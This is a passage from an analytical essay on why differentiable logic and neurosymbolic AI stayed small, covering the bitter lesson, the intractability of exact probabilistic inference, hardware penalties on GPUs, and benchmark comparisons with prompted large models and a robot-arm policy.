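So 7,825 completes a triple whichever group it is put in. To prove that no grouping avoids a triple, the program split the problem into a million parts, which 800 processor cores solved in about two days.

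This refutes the idea that symbolic methods can't use large amounts of computation, but it is consistent with Sutton's essay, because a solver is a general search program. The same software can check a chip design, and the program that translated the triples problem into logic had only 19 lines.

People did help the program. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the default settings. They then adjusted by hand the constants that determine how the program divides the problem, which reduced the total to 35,000. On 800 cores, that cut the running time from about 16 days to about two. The tuning sped up the job about as much as three doublings of computer speed would have, which fits Sutton's claim that human knowledge helps in the short term. Nothing in this case suggests that the tuning did any harm later.

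The success of these solvers doesn't mean that differentiable logic should have scaled too. A solver can stop once it finds one set of values that works, whereas DeepProbLog has to account for every set that works, which is generally much harder.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton is ambivalent about large language models, though people often cite the bitter lesson as a reason to build larger ones. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton said that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he would count as another instance of the lesson.

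The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Training of this kind had already produced models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that one can always start with human knowledge, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because people get locked into that approach. The history of Go partly supports both men. AlphaGo reached the top level of play with the help of human games, and AlphaGo Zero then surpassed it without them.

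In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use far more computation, but the text on the internet is finite and will eventually limit them.

If he is right about this, the comparison with differentiable logic needs restating. Language models absorb far more human knowledge than any logic program contains, so the amount of knowledge can't be what kept differentiable logic small. The labour of supplying that knowledge is a more likely reason. People had already written the training text for other purposes, and a larger model could learn from more of it without anyone selecting the relevant facts. But somebody has to write each new rule in a logic program, as the staff of the Cyc project did for common sense over decades.

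Sutton's warning against hand-crafted symbolic parts comes from the same lesson, which he told Nature in November 2025 "still applies to today's AI". Yet he had earlier described the lesson to Patel as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. He also told Sequoia Capital that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" in principle. His warning therefore assumes that the historical pattern will continue, and it is as strong as the historical evidence for that pattern.

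### Does the lesson apply to differentiable logic?

Differentiable logic searches for proofs and learns by gradient descent, so it uses both of Sutton's general methods, but it usually starts with hand-written rules as well. The bitter lesson therefore explains very little about why it stayed small, because people who now blame the rules could have credited the search and learning if it had become a great success.

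Language models present the same difficulty. A supporter of the bitter lesson could explain their continued lead by their use of computation, or their being overtaken by their reliance on human text. Nielsen raises a related complaint about Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win. The claim sets no time limit, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to work on for the next ten years. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers.

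Vague terms can also protect the lesson from counterexamples. Marcus says some people answer him by calling evolution a form of learning, so that even animals' inborn abilities count as learned. He replies that "learning" would then cover every kind of change, including the formation of rocks.

AlphaZero also started with rules, but the rules of chess leave nearly all the difficulty of winning to search and learning. In Sum5, by contrast, the supplied program does all the adding, so once the network reads the digits perfectly, more computation can't improve the answers. So the bitter lesson does apply to systems with hand-written rules, and it correctly implies that their performance will level off.

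The general-methods explanation is much weaker for systems that learn their rules. Evans and Grefenstette's system came close to what Sutton recommends, but it still ran out of memory. Explaining that failure also requires the intrinsic-cost explanation, or the possibility that better engineering might have solved the problem.

The four contests may also be a poor guide to the tasks differentiable logic is used for. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rezende's counterexamples include protein folding and particle physics, where researchers made rapid progress by combining machine learning with known symmetries. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture look like a cat, but addition is easy to define, and a correct definition never becomes obsolete. Differentiable logic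 is limited because such complete definitions are available for only a small share of the tasks people want AI to do.

Evidence could refute the bitter lesson only if its terms were fixed in advance. Researchers could choose a task and two methods, and count as built-in knowledge everything that people have to write specifically for that task, including rules, features and labels. They would then measure each method's performance as its computation grows a thousandfold. The lesson holds if the method with less built-in knowledge finishes ahead, even if it started behind, and fails if the other method stays ahead throughout.

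Nobody ran the historical contests this way, but they give a rough idea of the likely results. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation lost to a learned one, as the bitter lesson implies. Stockfish's long lead over Leela Chess Zero is evidence against the lesson, but that evidence is weaker because Stockfish used Leela's data.

If this version is right, differentiable logic systems that learn their rules should gain more from extra computation than those with fixed rules. Large models should also overtake both kinds on those systems' own benchmarks, but that result alone can't rule out the circumstance explanation, because large models have had much more computation and engineering effort.

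## Computing cost: how it grows and how much of it is due to hardware

A program's running time depends on its growth rate, which is how quickly the number of steps rises as the problem gets larger, and its constant factor, which is the time a machine needs for each step. A faster chip shrinks the constant factor, but only a different algorithm or a less exact answer can change the growth rate. The problem for differentiable logic was mostly the constant factor if it stayed small because the chips didn't suit it, and the growth rate if the cause was its own inference.

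*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Their research group, Epoch AI, sees some evidence of a slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant.

Five years of growth at that pace would give a laboratory about 98 times as much computing power (2.5⁵). If a problem with n facts takes 2ⁿ steps, the laboratory could handle only 6.6 more facts. If it takes n³ steps, the laboratory could handle a problem 4.6 times as large, because 4.6³ is about 98. A laboratory that could handle 100 facts would get to 106 in the first case and 460 in the second.

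### Why exact inference is intractable

The four-edge example is a square with two routes between opposite corners. The Pathfinder program lays a larger grid of the same kind over each image, and the numbers grow quickly. Counting only routes that never visit a point twice, they are:

| Points in the grid | Edges | Proofs that opposite corners connect | Possible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
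| 3 × 3 | 12 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 4 × 4 | 24 | 184 | 17 million |
| 5 × 5 | 40 | 8,512 | 1.1 trillion |
| 6 × 6 | 60 | 1,262,816 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Exact inference adds up the probabilities of all the worlds in which the conclusion holds. Good solvers group the worlds instead of listing them one by one. This works very well on some problems, but there is strong reason to think that no method works well on all of them. If every fact has probability one half, all worlds are equally likely, so the probability of the conclusion times the number of worlds gives the number of worlds in which it holds. A fast general method for inference could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, and so determine whether it has any. That would be enough to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do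 this. Counting problems this hard are called #P-complete. A classic example is finding the exact probability that two points in an unreliable network are connected, so the path program is one of the hard cases.

Training needs gradients, and *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proved that these are no easier to compute than probabilities. The derivative of a conclusion's probability with respect to a fact's probability equals the probability of the conclusion if the fact is true, minus its probability if the fact is false. For edge b-d this is 0.93 - 0.30 = 0.63, the same value that calculus gave. Anyone who can compute the probabilities can therefore compute the gradients, and the converse also holds. Even approximating a gradient to within a guaranteed percentage is NP-hard in general.

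This result has an important exception. If a program can list all the proofs of a conclusion, random sampling approximates the conclusion's probability well in reasonable time. The difficulty is then the length of the list, which already exceeds a million proofs for a 6 × 6 grid.

Inference can also become easier during training. Maene and colleagues trained a network to read two four-digit numbers from images, given only their sum. One way to estimate the gradient is to draw random guesses for the digits and see which give the right sum. These estimates are too inaccurate to be useful at first, because very few guesses are right (about one in 25,500 for a sum of 3,916). After about 700 training steps, the network was confident enough about most digits for the estimates to be accurate. But as the number of facts grows, the network must get a larger share of them right before inference becomes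 easier, so training on a large problem may never reach that stage.

Another way to save time is to do the hard work once. As Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) explain in *KLay*, many systems first compile the logic into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the four-edge example, the circuit could be

P = ab × bd + (1 - ab × bd) × ac × cd

Once a program has found this formula, it can reuse it for every image with the same four possible edges, doing only a few multiplications each time. The time for each use is proportional to the size of the circuit. But finding the circuit is itself #P-hard, and the result can be enormous. Compilation helps most when many examples share the same logic, as in digit addition, and less in CLUTRR, where each story has its own people and relations.

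### What the approximations give up

Scallop avoids most of this computation by keeping only the k most probable proofs. With k = 1, it keeps the proof through b in the four-edge example and drops the one through c. The formula shrinks to P = ab × bd, and the value falls from 0.804 to 0.72.

The approximation avoids exponential computation because finding the most probable path takes little computation, even on a large grid. If each edge has length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, the most probable path is the shortest one, and ordinary route-planning algorithms can find it without listing the others.

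Dropping a-c and c-d from the formula makes the training signal poorer. The derivative of P is now 0.8 for a-b, 0.9 for b-d, and zero for a-c and c-d. For a "yes" label, the loss gradients are -0.8/0.72 = -1.11 for a-b and -0.9/0.72 = -1.25 for b-d, both about 60% larger in magnitude than the exact values. For a "no" label, they are 0.8/0.28 = 2.86 and 0.9/0.28 = 3.21, which equal the exact values, but the gradients for a-c and c-d are still zero.

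If the line in the image runs through c, exact inference would raise the score of c-d slightly. Top-1 raises only the scores of the two wrong edges, which makes the wrong proof more likely to rank first next time. The network can still recover, because it uses the same weights to score every edge and can learn what a line looks like from images where the top proof is correct. Setting k = 2 would fix this example, which has only two proofs, but larger problems need a much larger k.

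In Sum5, 6,000 combinations of five digits add up to 23. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so each combination has a probability of about 0.00001, and all 6,000 together have about 0.06. If the system keeps only one proof, it learns from one arbitrary combination out of the 6,000.

*DOLPHIN* (Naik, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that can either keep only the top k proofs or add up the probabilities of all of them. Keeping the top k was less accurate by an average of 72 percentage points on sums of 5, 10 and 15 digits, but more accurate by 42 points on handwritten formulas.

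Simple addition is correct for digit sums because two different combinations of digits can't both be right. But both routes in the four-edge example can exist at once, and adding their probabilities gives 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, which Dolphin would cap at 1. At the cap, a small change in an edge's score doesn't change the answer, so the gradient is zero for all four edges. A programmer therefore has to choose an approximation that suits the task, or try several.

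Maene and colleagues tested the approximations on harder logical formulas from an annual competition for programs that count solutions. They chose formulas that exact solvers could still handle, so that they knew the true gradients. Taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" gave gradients with a similarity of about 0.1 to the true ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They then used the approximate gradients to train towards a solution of 33 easier formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables. None of the fast approximations succeeded consistently, even though the formulas were well within the reach of exact solvers. Competition formulas are much more intricate than the typical Scallop program, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to every neurosymbolic task.

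### The hardware lottery

Some of the computing cost may be due to hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation and deep convolutional networks by the 1980s, but the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as a promising approach. She blames the delay largely on ordinary processors, which handle matrix multiplication poorly. GPUs, which engineers had developed for graphics, were much better at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

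Logic has had favourable hardware too. Hooker notes that several specialised machines of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, suited the logic language Prolog and the symbolic language Lisp. Most mainstream AI research was symbolic until the mid-1980s, and she thinks it was popular partly because it fitted the existing tools. The specialised machines didn't lead to general AI systems, but this is weak evidence about how differentiable logic would do on suitable chips, because they had very little computing power by today's standards and nobody was using them to train neural networks through logical rules.

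Chips are expensive and slow to develop, so it is hard for a small field to get its own. Hooker says that a new generation costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and that a design pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore concentrate on matrix multiplication. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

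The advantage may be growing. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If logic programs gained only from the raw power, they fell further behind that year by a factor of about 1.8.

The main weakness of such arguments, as Hooker acknowledges, is that it's hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But researchers can measure how badly today's chips run symbolic programs and how performance changes when the chips and programs are better matched.

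### How large the penalty is

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, and it is fastest when they read neighbouring memory addresses. Matrix multiplication fits this pattern well and reuses each number many times after fetching it. A logic program tends to follow links from fact to fact, with little arithmetic at each step, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

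Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CogSys*, measured this in a system called NVSA, which solves visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its symbolic part did 19% of the arithmetic but took 87% of the running time. The GPU's arithmetic units were about 5% busy during typical symbolic operations, compared with 90% during matrix multiplication. From the shares of time and arithmetic, a symbolic operation took about 28 times as long as a neural one:

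(87 ÷ 19) ÷ (13 ÷ 81) ≈ 28

This does not mean that better hardware could make the system 28 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share s of the running time becomes f times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 - s) + s ÷ f)

Here s, the symbolic part's share of the running time, is 0.87. Even if the symbolic part took no time, the neural part would take 13% of the original time, so the system could run at most about 7.7 times faster (1 ÷ 0.13). If symbolic operations became as fast as neural ones, the system would run about 6.2 times faster.

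NVSA is also an extreme case. It represents symbols as long lists of numbers and combines them with a special kind of multiplication instead of running a logic program. An earlier study, *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), profiled seven systems, including two that are closer to differentiable logic. The symbolic part took 52% of the running time in Logic Tensor Networks and 45% in Logical Neural Networks, which build logical formulas out of artificial neurons. By Amdahl's law, removing it completely would make them only 2.1 and 1.8 times as fast.

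Specialized chips can help much more with the symbolic part itself. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a chip for logic and probability calculations that runs 12 to 50 times faster than desktop GPUs and the small "edge" GPUs in robots and other devices. Some of the gain comes from an algorithm that prunes the calculation first, so the hardware accounts for only part of the speedup.

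These programs used the GPU more fully than NVSA did. They kept its arithmetic units 29% to 53% busy during symbolic and probabilistic operations, compared with 98% during matrix multiplication. Symbolic work took at most 64% of the running time in the six systems tested. If the neural part still ran on a GPU at the same speed, even a chip that did the symbolic work instantly would make a whole system at most 2.8 times faster, so a 50-fold gain can't come from faster logic alone.

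Five of the six systems, including Google DeepMind's geometry-proof program AlphaGeometry, attach a language model to a solver or a probabilistic model. The results therefore show that a logic chip would be useful for neurosymbolic AI in general. They are less informative about training a network through logical rules, where the same program has to run many thousands of times and return a gradient each time.

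### Moving logic onto GPUs

Lobster offers a more direct test because it runs the same logic programs as Scallop, but on a GPU. Biberstein and colleagues report that it was 5.3 times faster than Scallop on average across their applications, and between 1.2 and 16 times faster in training. Both systems give the same results after the same number of passes through the data, so these figures measure only speed.

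Training on Pathfinder took 32 hours instead of 41, a speedup of only 1.3 times. The team attributes this to Amdahl's law, since the neural network was already running on a GPU. The 16-fold speedup came from a maze game. Scallop must have spent at least 94% of its time on logic in that game, because otherwise the rest of the work would have kept the speedup below 16.

Lobster needed about 11,000 lines of new code, which is modest for a system of this kind. That supports the circumstance explanation, since a small team found a large speed-up that had apparently been available for years. But the team also had to simplify the logic. Lobster keeps only one proof of each conclusion and limits the number of facts in that proof, while Scallop can keep several proofs. Lobster therefore misses gradients, as in the top-1 example, although the team found one proof sufficient for most practical applications.

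The GPU also did not make exact inference practical. For comparison, the team ran ProbLog, which calculates exact probabilities on an ordinary processor, on two tasks from program analysis and biology, and all but one of the runs reached the two-hour time limit. Biberstein and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible structures in an image grows exponentially with its size and the difficulty of its lines.

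Exact methods can use GPUs once the compilation is done. Maene and colleagues sorted each compiled circuit into layers, so that a GPU could calculate a whole layer at once with operations that standard machine-learning software already included. This made circuits run several orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier methods. Other researchers had concluded that compiled circuits were too irregular for GPUs or needed too much memory traffic, but the speedup showed that the chips were adequate and the data needed a better arrangement.

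Dolphin divides the work differently. An ordinary processor handles the symbols, such as working out that 7 + 5 = 12, while a GPU handles the probabilities for many examples at once. Naik and colleagues found it between 1.7 and 62 times faster than earlier systems on the tasks where they compared them. The digit sums are the most informative:

| Digits to add | Dolphin | Scallop | Scallop's time ÷ Dolphin's | Logic Tensor Networks |
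|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 seconds | 15 minutes | 17 | 93 seconds |
| 10 | 105 seconds | 57 minutes | 33 | Out of memory |
| 15 | 157 seconds | 2 hours 4 minutes | 47 | Out of memory |

Dolphin reduces the constant factor, and its computing time also grows more slowly than Scallop's. From 5 digits to 15, Dolphin's time grows about threefold and Scallop's about eightfold, so Dolphin's advantage nearly triples. A smaller constant factor alone would have left that advantage about the same in every row.

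Logic Tensor Networks ran out of memory because they represented every combination of digits. Ten digits have 10 billion combinations, which at four bytes each would fill 40 gigabytes, but the GPU had only 11. Having 98 times as much memory would raise the limit only from nine digits to eleven.

Dolphin avoids going through every combination of digits by adding one digit at a time and keeping only the probability of each running total. After 14 digits there are 127 possible totals, from 0 to 126, and it doesn't matter which digits produced them. Fifteen digits have 10¹⁵ combinations, but this method computes the exact answer with fewer than 10,000 multiplications per example.

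This is the strongest evidence that exponential growth is sometimes avoidable, but whether it can be avoided depends on the task. A running total is a short summary of everything that came before, and many problems have no such summary. For example, a program that worked through a grid row by row would have to remember which points in the current row were already connected, and the number of possible sets of connections grows exponentially with the width of the grid.

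### What a faster machine buys

The value of these speed-ups depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Source of the speed-up | Times faster | Extra facts if the cost is 2ⁿ | Increase in problem size if the cost is n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster's average gain over Scallop | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 times |
| Removing all symbolic work from NVSA | 7.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 times |
| REASON's largest gain over a GPU | 50 | 5.6 | 3.7 times |
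| Five years of growth at 2.5-fold a year | 98 | 6.6 | 4.6 times |
| REASON's largest gain and five years of growth | 4,900 | 12.3 | 17 times |

The hardware penalty is real, but removing it would not have made exact inference practical on large problems. Where the cost is 2ⁿ, even the most generous combination in the table lets a program handle only 12 more facts. So supporters of the circumstance explanation can't rely on better chips alone for such programs.

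The penalty matters more for approximate systems, because the computation they need often grows much more slowly. Scallop took almost 32 hours to train on Pathfinder images of 256 by 256 pixels, while Dolphin took five and a half. Differences like this determine whether a researcher can try an idea several times a week or only once or twice. But faster hardware can't restore the gradients that an approximation discards. It can make a larger k practical, which helps a great deal with 12 proofs but hardly at all with a million.

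### Did poor tools hold back better algorithms?

Defenders of differentiable logic can reply that the growth rate isn't fixed either. People discover better algorithms by running experiments, and slow tools mean fewer experiments. With neural networks, GPUs made deeper models practical, and researchers then learned how to design and train them. On this view, the circumstance explanation covers the growth rate as well as the constant factor, because an idea like Dolphin's might have come years earlier in a better-equipped field.

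There is some evidence for this reply. The mistaken belief that circuits couldn't run well on GPUs may have discouraged people from trying, and both Lobster and Dolphin are recent. The theorems don't rule it out either, because a proof that some logic programs are hard doesn't show that the useful ones are. Satisfiability solving and neural network training are also intractable in the worst case, yet both work well on many problems people care about.

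But progress in exact inference did not depend on GPUs. Researchers have worked on counting solutions for decades because it is useful for other kinds of probabilistic reasoning, and they hold an annual competition for the best programs. These programs run on ordinary processors, which suit irregular logic fairly well, and they have improved considerably without removing the exponential growth. When Maene and colleagues tested approximate solvers that offered better guarantees or searched for the most probable solutions, none could fully match the best exact solver. This makes it less likely that researchers missed a general shortcut because their tools were poor, though there may be many more shortcuts for particular tasks.

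Faster tools also haven't yet changed what people use differentiable logic for. Lobster runs existing Scallop programs unchanged, and Dolphin's hardest tests are longer sums, longer formulas, larger images and more videos. Someone still has to write the rules for each task, as the general-methods explanation predicts. But the tools date only from 2024 and 2025, so it is too early to rule out the circumstance explanation on this evidence. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs by the mid-2000s, but the breakthrough in image recognition didn't come until 2012.

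## Controlled comparisons of logic-trained systems and large models

If the general-methods explanation is right, large pretrained models should match and then surpass logic-trained systems on those systems' own benchmarks. Stein and colleagues tested this directly on five benchmarks, comparing training a network through a program with the alternative they recommend, a prompted model with a program.

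### Training against prompting on five benchmarks

The benchmarks included Sum5, CLUTRR and HWF5. HWF5 is a version of the handwritten formulas with three digits and two operators. CLEVR consists of questions about images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, such as what the green cylinder is made of. The Leaf task is to identify a plant's species from a photograph of one leaf, and its program is a decision tree that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture.

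The trained systems were Scallop and ISED. ISED runs an ordinary program on sampled symbols and estimates a learning signal from the results, so the program doesn't have to be differentiable. The prompted models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose sizes are not public, and others with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each prompt included two to nine worked examples. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model to show the effect of scale.

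| Benchmark | Best trained system | Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 72 billion | Best prompted model | Training minus prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | 97.5 (Scallop) | 7.5 | 59.5 | 79.0 | 86.0 (GPT-4o) | +11.5 |
| HWF5 | 96.6 (Scallop) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 25.0 | 71.0 (Gemini) | +25.6 |
| CLUTRR | 40.0 (Scallop) | 56.0 | 64.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 (Qwen) | -39.0 |
| Leaf | 82.3 (ISED) | 21.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 50.9 (GPT-4o) | +31.4 |
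| CLEVR | 75.0 (Scallop) | 25.0 | 65.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 (Qwen) | -15.0 |

Training did better on three benchmarks and prompting on two. Every Qwen score rose with size, but scores in other model families did not always rise. InternVL scored 2.5%, 14% and 0% on HWF5 at 8, 38 and 78 billion parameters. The largest version got 83% of the digit sums right, so it could read digits and probably failed on the operators or the answer format. Llama's score on Leaf fell from 25.5% with 11 billion parameters to 17.8% with 90 billion.

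On CLUTRR, prompting even the smallest Qwen beat Scallop by 16 points, presumably because the model had learned a lot in pretraining about how people describe their relatives.

The Sum5 gap looks larger than the underlying difference in digit recognition. A sum is usually right only if all five digits are read correctly, so 97.5% accuracy on sums corresponds to about 99.5% on digits, and 86% on sums to about 97% on digits. The same calculation for HWF5 gives about 99% accuracy on symbols for Scallop and 93% for Gemini. To save money, the team ran GPT-4o only on Sum5 and Leaf. It was the best prompted model on both, so it might have narrowed the HWF5 gap too.

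GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are at least about two years old, and current models are far stronger. A modest improvement in reading handwriting would close most of the gap on Sum5 and HWF5. Results on Leaf are harder to predict because its program relies on properties that a photograph may not show.

Part of the trained systems' lead came from fitting dataset quirks. In one Sum5 example, the last digit looks like a 1, but the dataset counts it as a 2. Gemini read it as a 1 and got the sum wrong, while Scallop's network read it as a 2. Stein and colleagues suspect the network had memorized the image.

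They then added 3% random noise to the images, too little to make them harder for a person to read. The trained system lost 21 points on HWF5 and 11 on Leaf, while the prompted system lost 6 on each. The trained system would still be ahead on both benchmarks after losses of that size, but on Sum5 the noise pushed it below the prompted system.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A logic-trained network can learn the wrong symbols and still get every training label right. Suppose each example has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the program determines whether the digits differ. The only label is "yes" or "no". Now suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

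| True digits | Correct answer | Network's reading | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 1, 1 | no |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 0 | no |

The loss is already as low as it can be, so gradient descent doesn't correct the mistake. It appears only when somebody uses the network for another task. A program that adds the digits gets 2 for two zeros. If a program checks whether three images contain an odd number of 1s, every answer is wrong, because swapping 0s and 1s turns an odd count into an even one and vice versa.

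Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Stein and colleagues credit Emanuele Marconato and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2023. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the program and the data. A consistent swap would fail on Sum5, because a network that read every 7 as a 3 would add five 7s and get 15 instead of 35.

Stein and colleagues' term "symbol hallucination" also covers cases where the program is faulty, so that only wrong symbols lead to the right answer. In one CLUTRR story, the prompted model extracted the correct relations, but the program could not derive an answer from them. Scallop's network wrongly output that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then gave the expected answer.

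To measure how common this was, the team examined the problems that Scallop got right and Gemini with a program got wrong. Scallop had the correct symbols in none of these problems on CLUTRR, 16% on Leaf and 14% on CLEVR. Leaf has no official record of each leaf's properties, so ten people judged 45 of Scallop's readings. They rejected 59% of its edge readings and 60% of its shape readings. Their agreement on texture was barely above chance, which suggests that the photographs don't show texture clearly enough to judge.

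The sample excludes every problem that both systems solved, where the correct symbols are most likely to work, so these percentages do not apply to all of Scallop's correct answers. When a faulty program gives the wrong answer from the true symbols, a system using that program can only reach the right answer from wrong symbols. The measurement does show that much of Scallop's advantage on Leaf came from something other than better perception. Scallop's large lead on HWF5 may still be genuine, since the team did not measure symbols there.

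### What the comparison leaves mixed together

The result supports the claim that pretraining can replace training through logic, at least for recognizing symbols. It doesn't justify dropping the logic, because both sides used a program that a person had written. When Gemini reasoned step by step in words without a program, its accuracy on CLUTRR and CLEVR fell as the problems got longer, while the same model with a program stayed accurate.

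The large models also used far more computation than the logic-trained systems. A common estimate for pretraining is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 72 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scallop trains on Sum5 in about 15 minutes, which is roughly 10¹⁶ operations on a machine that does 10 trillion a second. The pretrained model would therefore need about 400 million times as much computation. Because pretraining serves every task the model does, the fair share to count for one task depends on how many tasks there are.

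Better scores for large models therefore fit both the general-methods and the circumstance explanations. To tell the two apart, Stein and colleagues would have needed to train a large pretrained model through the logic program as well. They call fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) a "middle ground" that will often be preferable to prompting, but they did not test it.

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) reach a similar conclusion about programs. They fine-tuned models that take both images and text on three tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The training images contained few objects and the test images contained more, but the rule for each task stayed the same. The models did well on images like those in training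 and failed on images with more objects.

Chen and colleagues' system prompts a model to name the objects and passes them to a logical circuit. If the model reads 640 and 280, the circuit adds them exactly. The system was consistently more accurate on the larger images. The team also tried having a language model do the reasoning or write the code for it, and found both unreliable on some tasks. Larger models were better at recognizing objects but not necessarily at reasoning.

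The circuit is the kind that exact differentiable logic systems compile, so the team could have sent gradients through it, but they chose a simpler design that didn't, and it was enough. This is good evidence for keeping exact rules when they are already known, though it only weakly supports training through them.

### Where training through symbols beat neural networks

The best-known win for differentiable logic is on Pathfinder, the dashed-line task. Biberstein and colleagues report 87.4% accuracy for the neurosymbolic system and 71.4% for a neural one. On the harder version, the neurosymbolic system scores 89.5% and the neural one scores 49.8%, which is no better than guessing because half of the answers are "yes".

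These figures come from the 2023 Scallop paper, whose neural baseline was already old. A plain transformer, the architecture behind language models, had scored the same 71.4% in Long Range Arena, a 2020 set of tests for long inputs. In 2021 Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced S4, a state-space sequence model that reads an image pixel by pixel and keeps a running summary of what it has read. S4 scored about 86% on Pathfinder and 88% on the harder version. A 2022 revision raised these scores to about 94% and 96%.

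So a neural network with no path rule had roughly matched the neurosymbolic system before Lobster existed, and then passed it. S4 is also general, since the same architecture handles text and sound. Pathfinder therefore can't support the claim that neural networks need explicit logic for this kind of problem. However, a person can inspect the edges the neurosymbolic system found, and it is reasonable to want that even if it means some loss of accuracy.

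Jiayuan Mao's work on CLEVR makes a stronger case because it measures how much data each method needs. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner runs its program on soft values, so gradients can pass through the program to the network during training. With a tenth of the training images, it answered about 99% of questions correctly. MAC, a neural model, also reached about 99% with all the images, but only about 67% with a tenth of them.

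The gain is large, and both systems used the same benchmark. But Mao and colleagues supplied the operations for answering questions, such as filtering objects by colour or counting them, and started with a network that had already learned to find objects. MAC had to learn more from the same images. The rivals also date from 2018, before anyone could prompt a pretrained model to describe a picture. In the test by Stein and colleagues, the largest Qwen reached 90% on CLEVR with two examples in the prompt. The setups differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but training through symbols is no longer the only way to reduce the need for labels.

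### A robot arm and the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ - 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 15 for four.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that control a simulated robot arm in a game played with blocks. The first is a hybrid that uses a classical planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out. The second is π0, a pretrained model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. The team fine-tuned one version of π0 to play the whole game and another to follow step-by-step instructions from a planner.

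| Task | Hybrid | π0, whole game | π0, with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, not in the training data | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy used in training | 0.85 megajoules | 68.5 megajoules | 64.9 megajoules |

Even with correct plans, π0 did not complete a single game (last column), which suggests that the symbolic system's advantage in the table came from something other than planning. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to inaccurate movements, such as repeatedly missing a block while trying to grasp it.

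Single-move success rates explain most of the three-block gap. If moves succeed or fail independently, a robot with 87% reliability completes seven moves in a row about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to the 34% that π0 achieved. At 99% reliability the figure is 93%, close to the hybrid's 95%. The match is partly luck, because π0's failures clustered early in the game, but it shows that the gap did not require a better planner.

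π0 failed to generalize to four blocks. If unreliable single moves had been its only problem, it would have succeeded about 12% of the time. Instead, it repeated the three-block solution and carried the first block to the right-hand platform rather than the middle one. The version given correct instructions made the same mistake, so it was also failing to follow commands it had seen in training.

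The training data also differed. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking and never saw a game, while π0 learned from 300 episodes. But the hybrid's smaller dataset also included human labels for the states and a record of which states could follow which, whereas π0 had to infer the rules from images and movements. The team had also left on a default data conversion that was wrong for their dataset, though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

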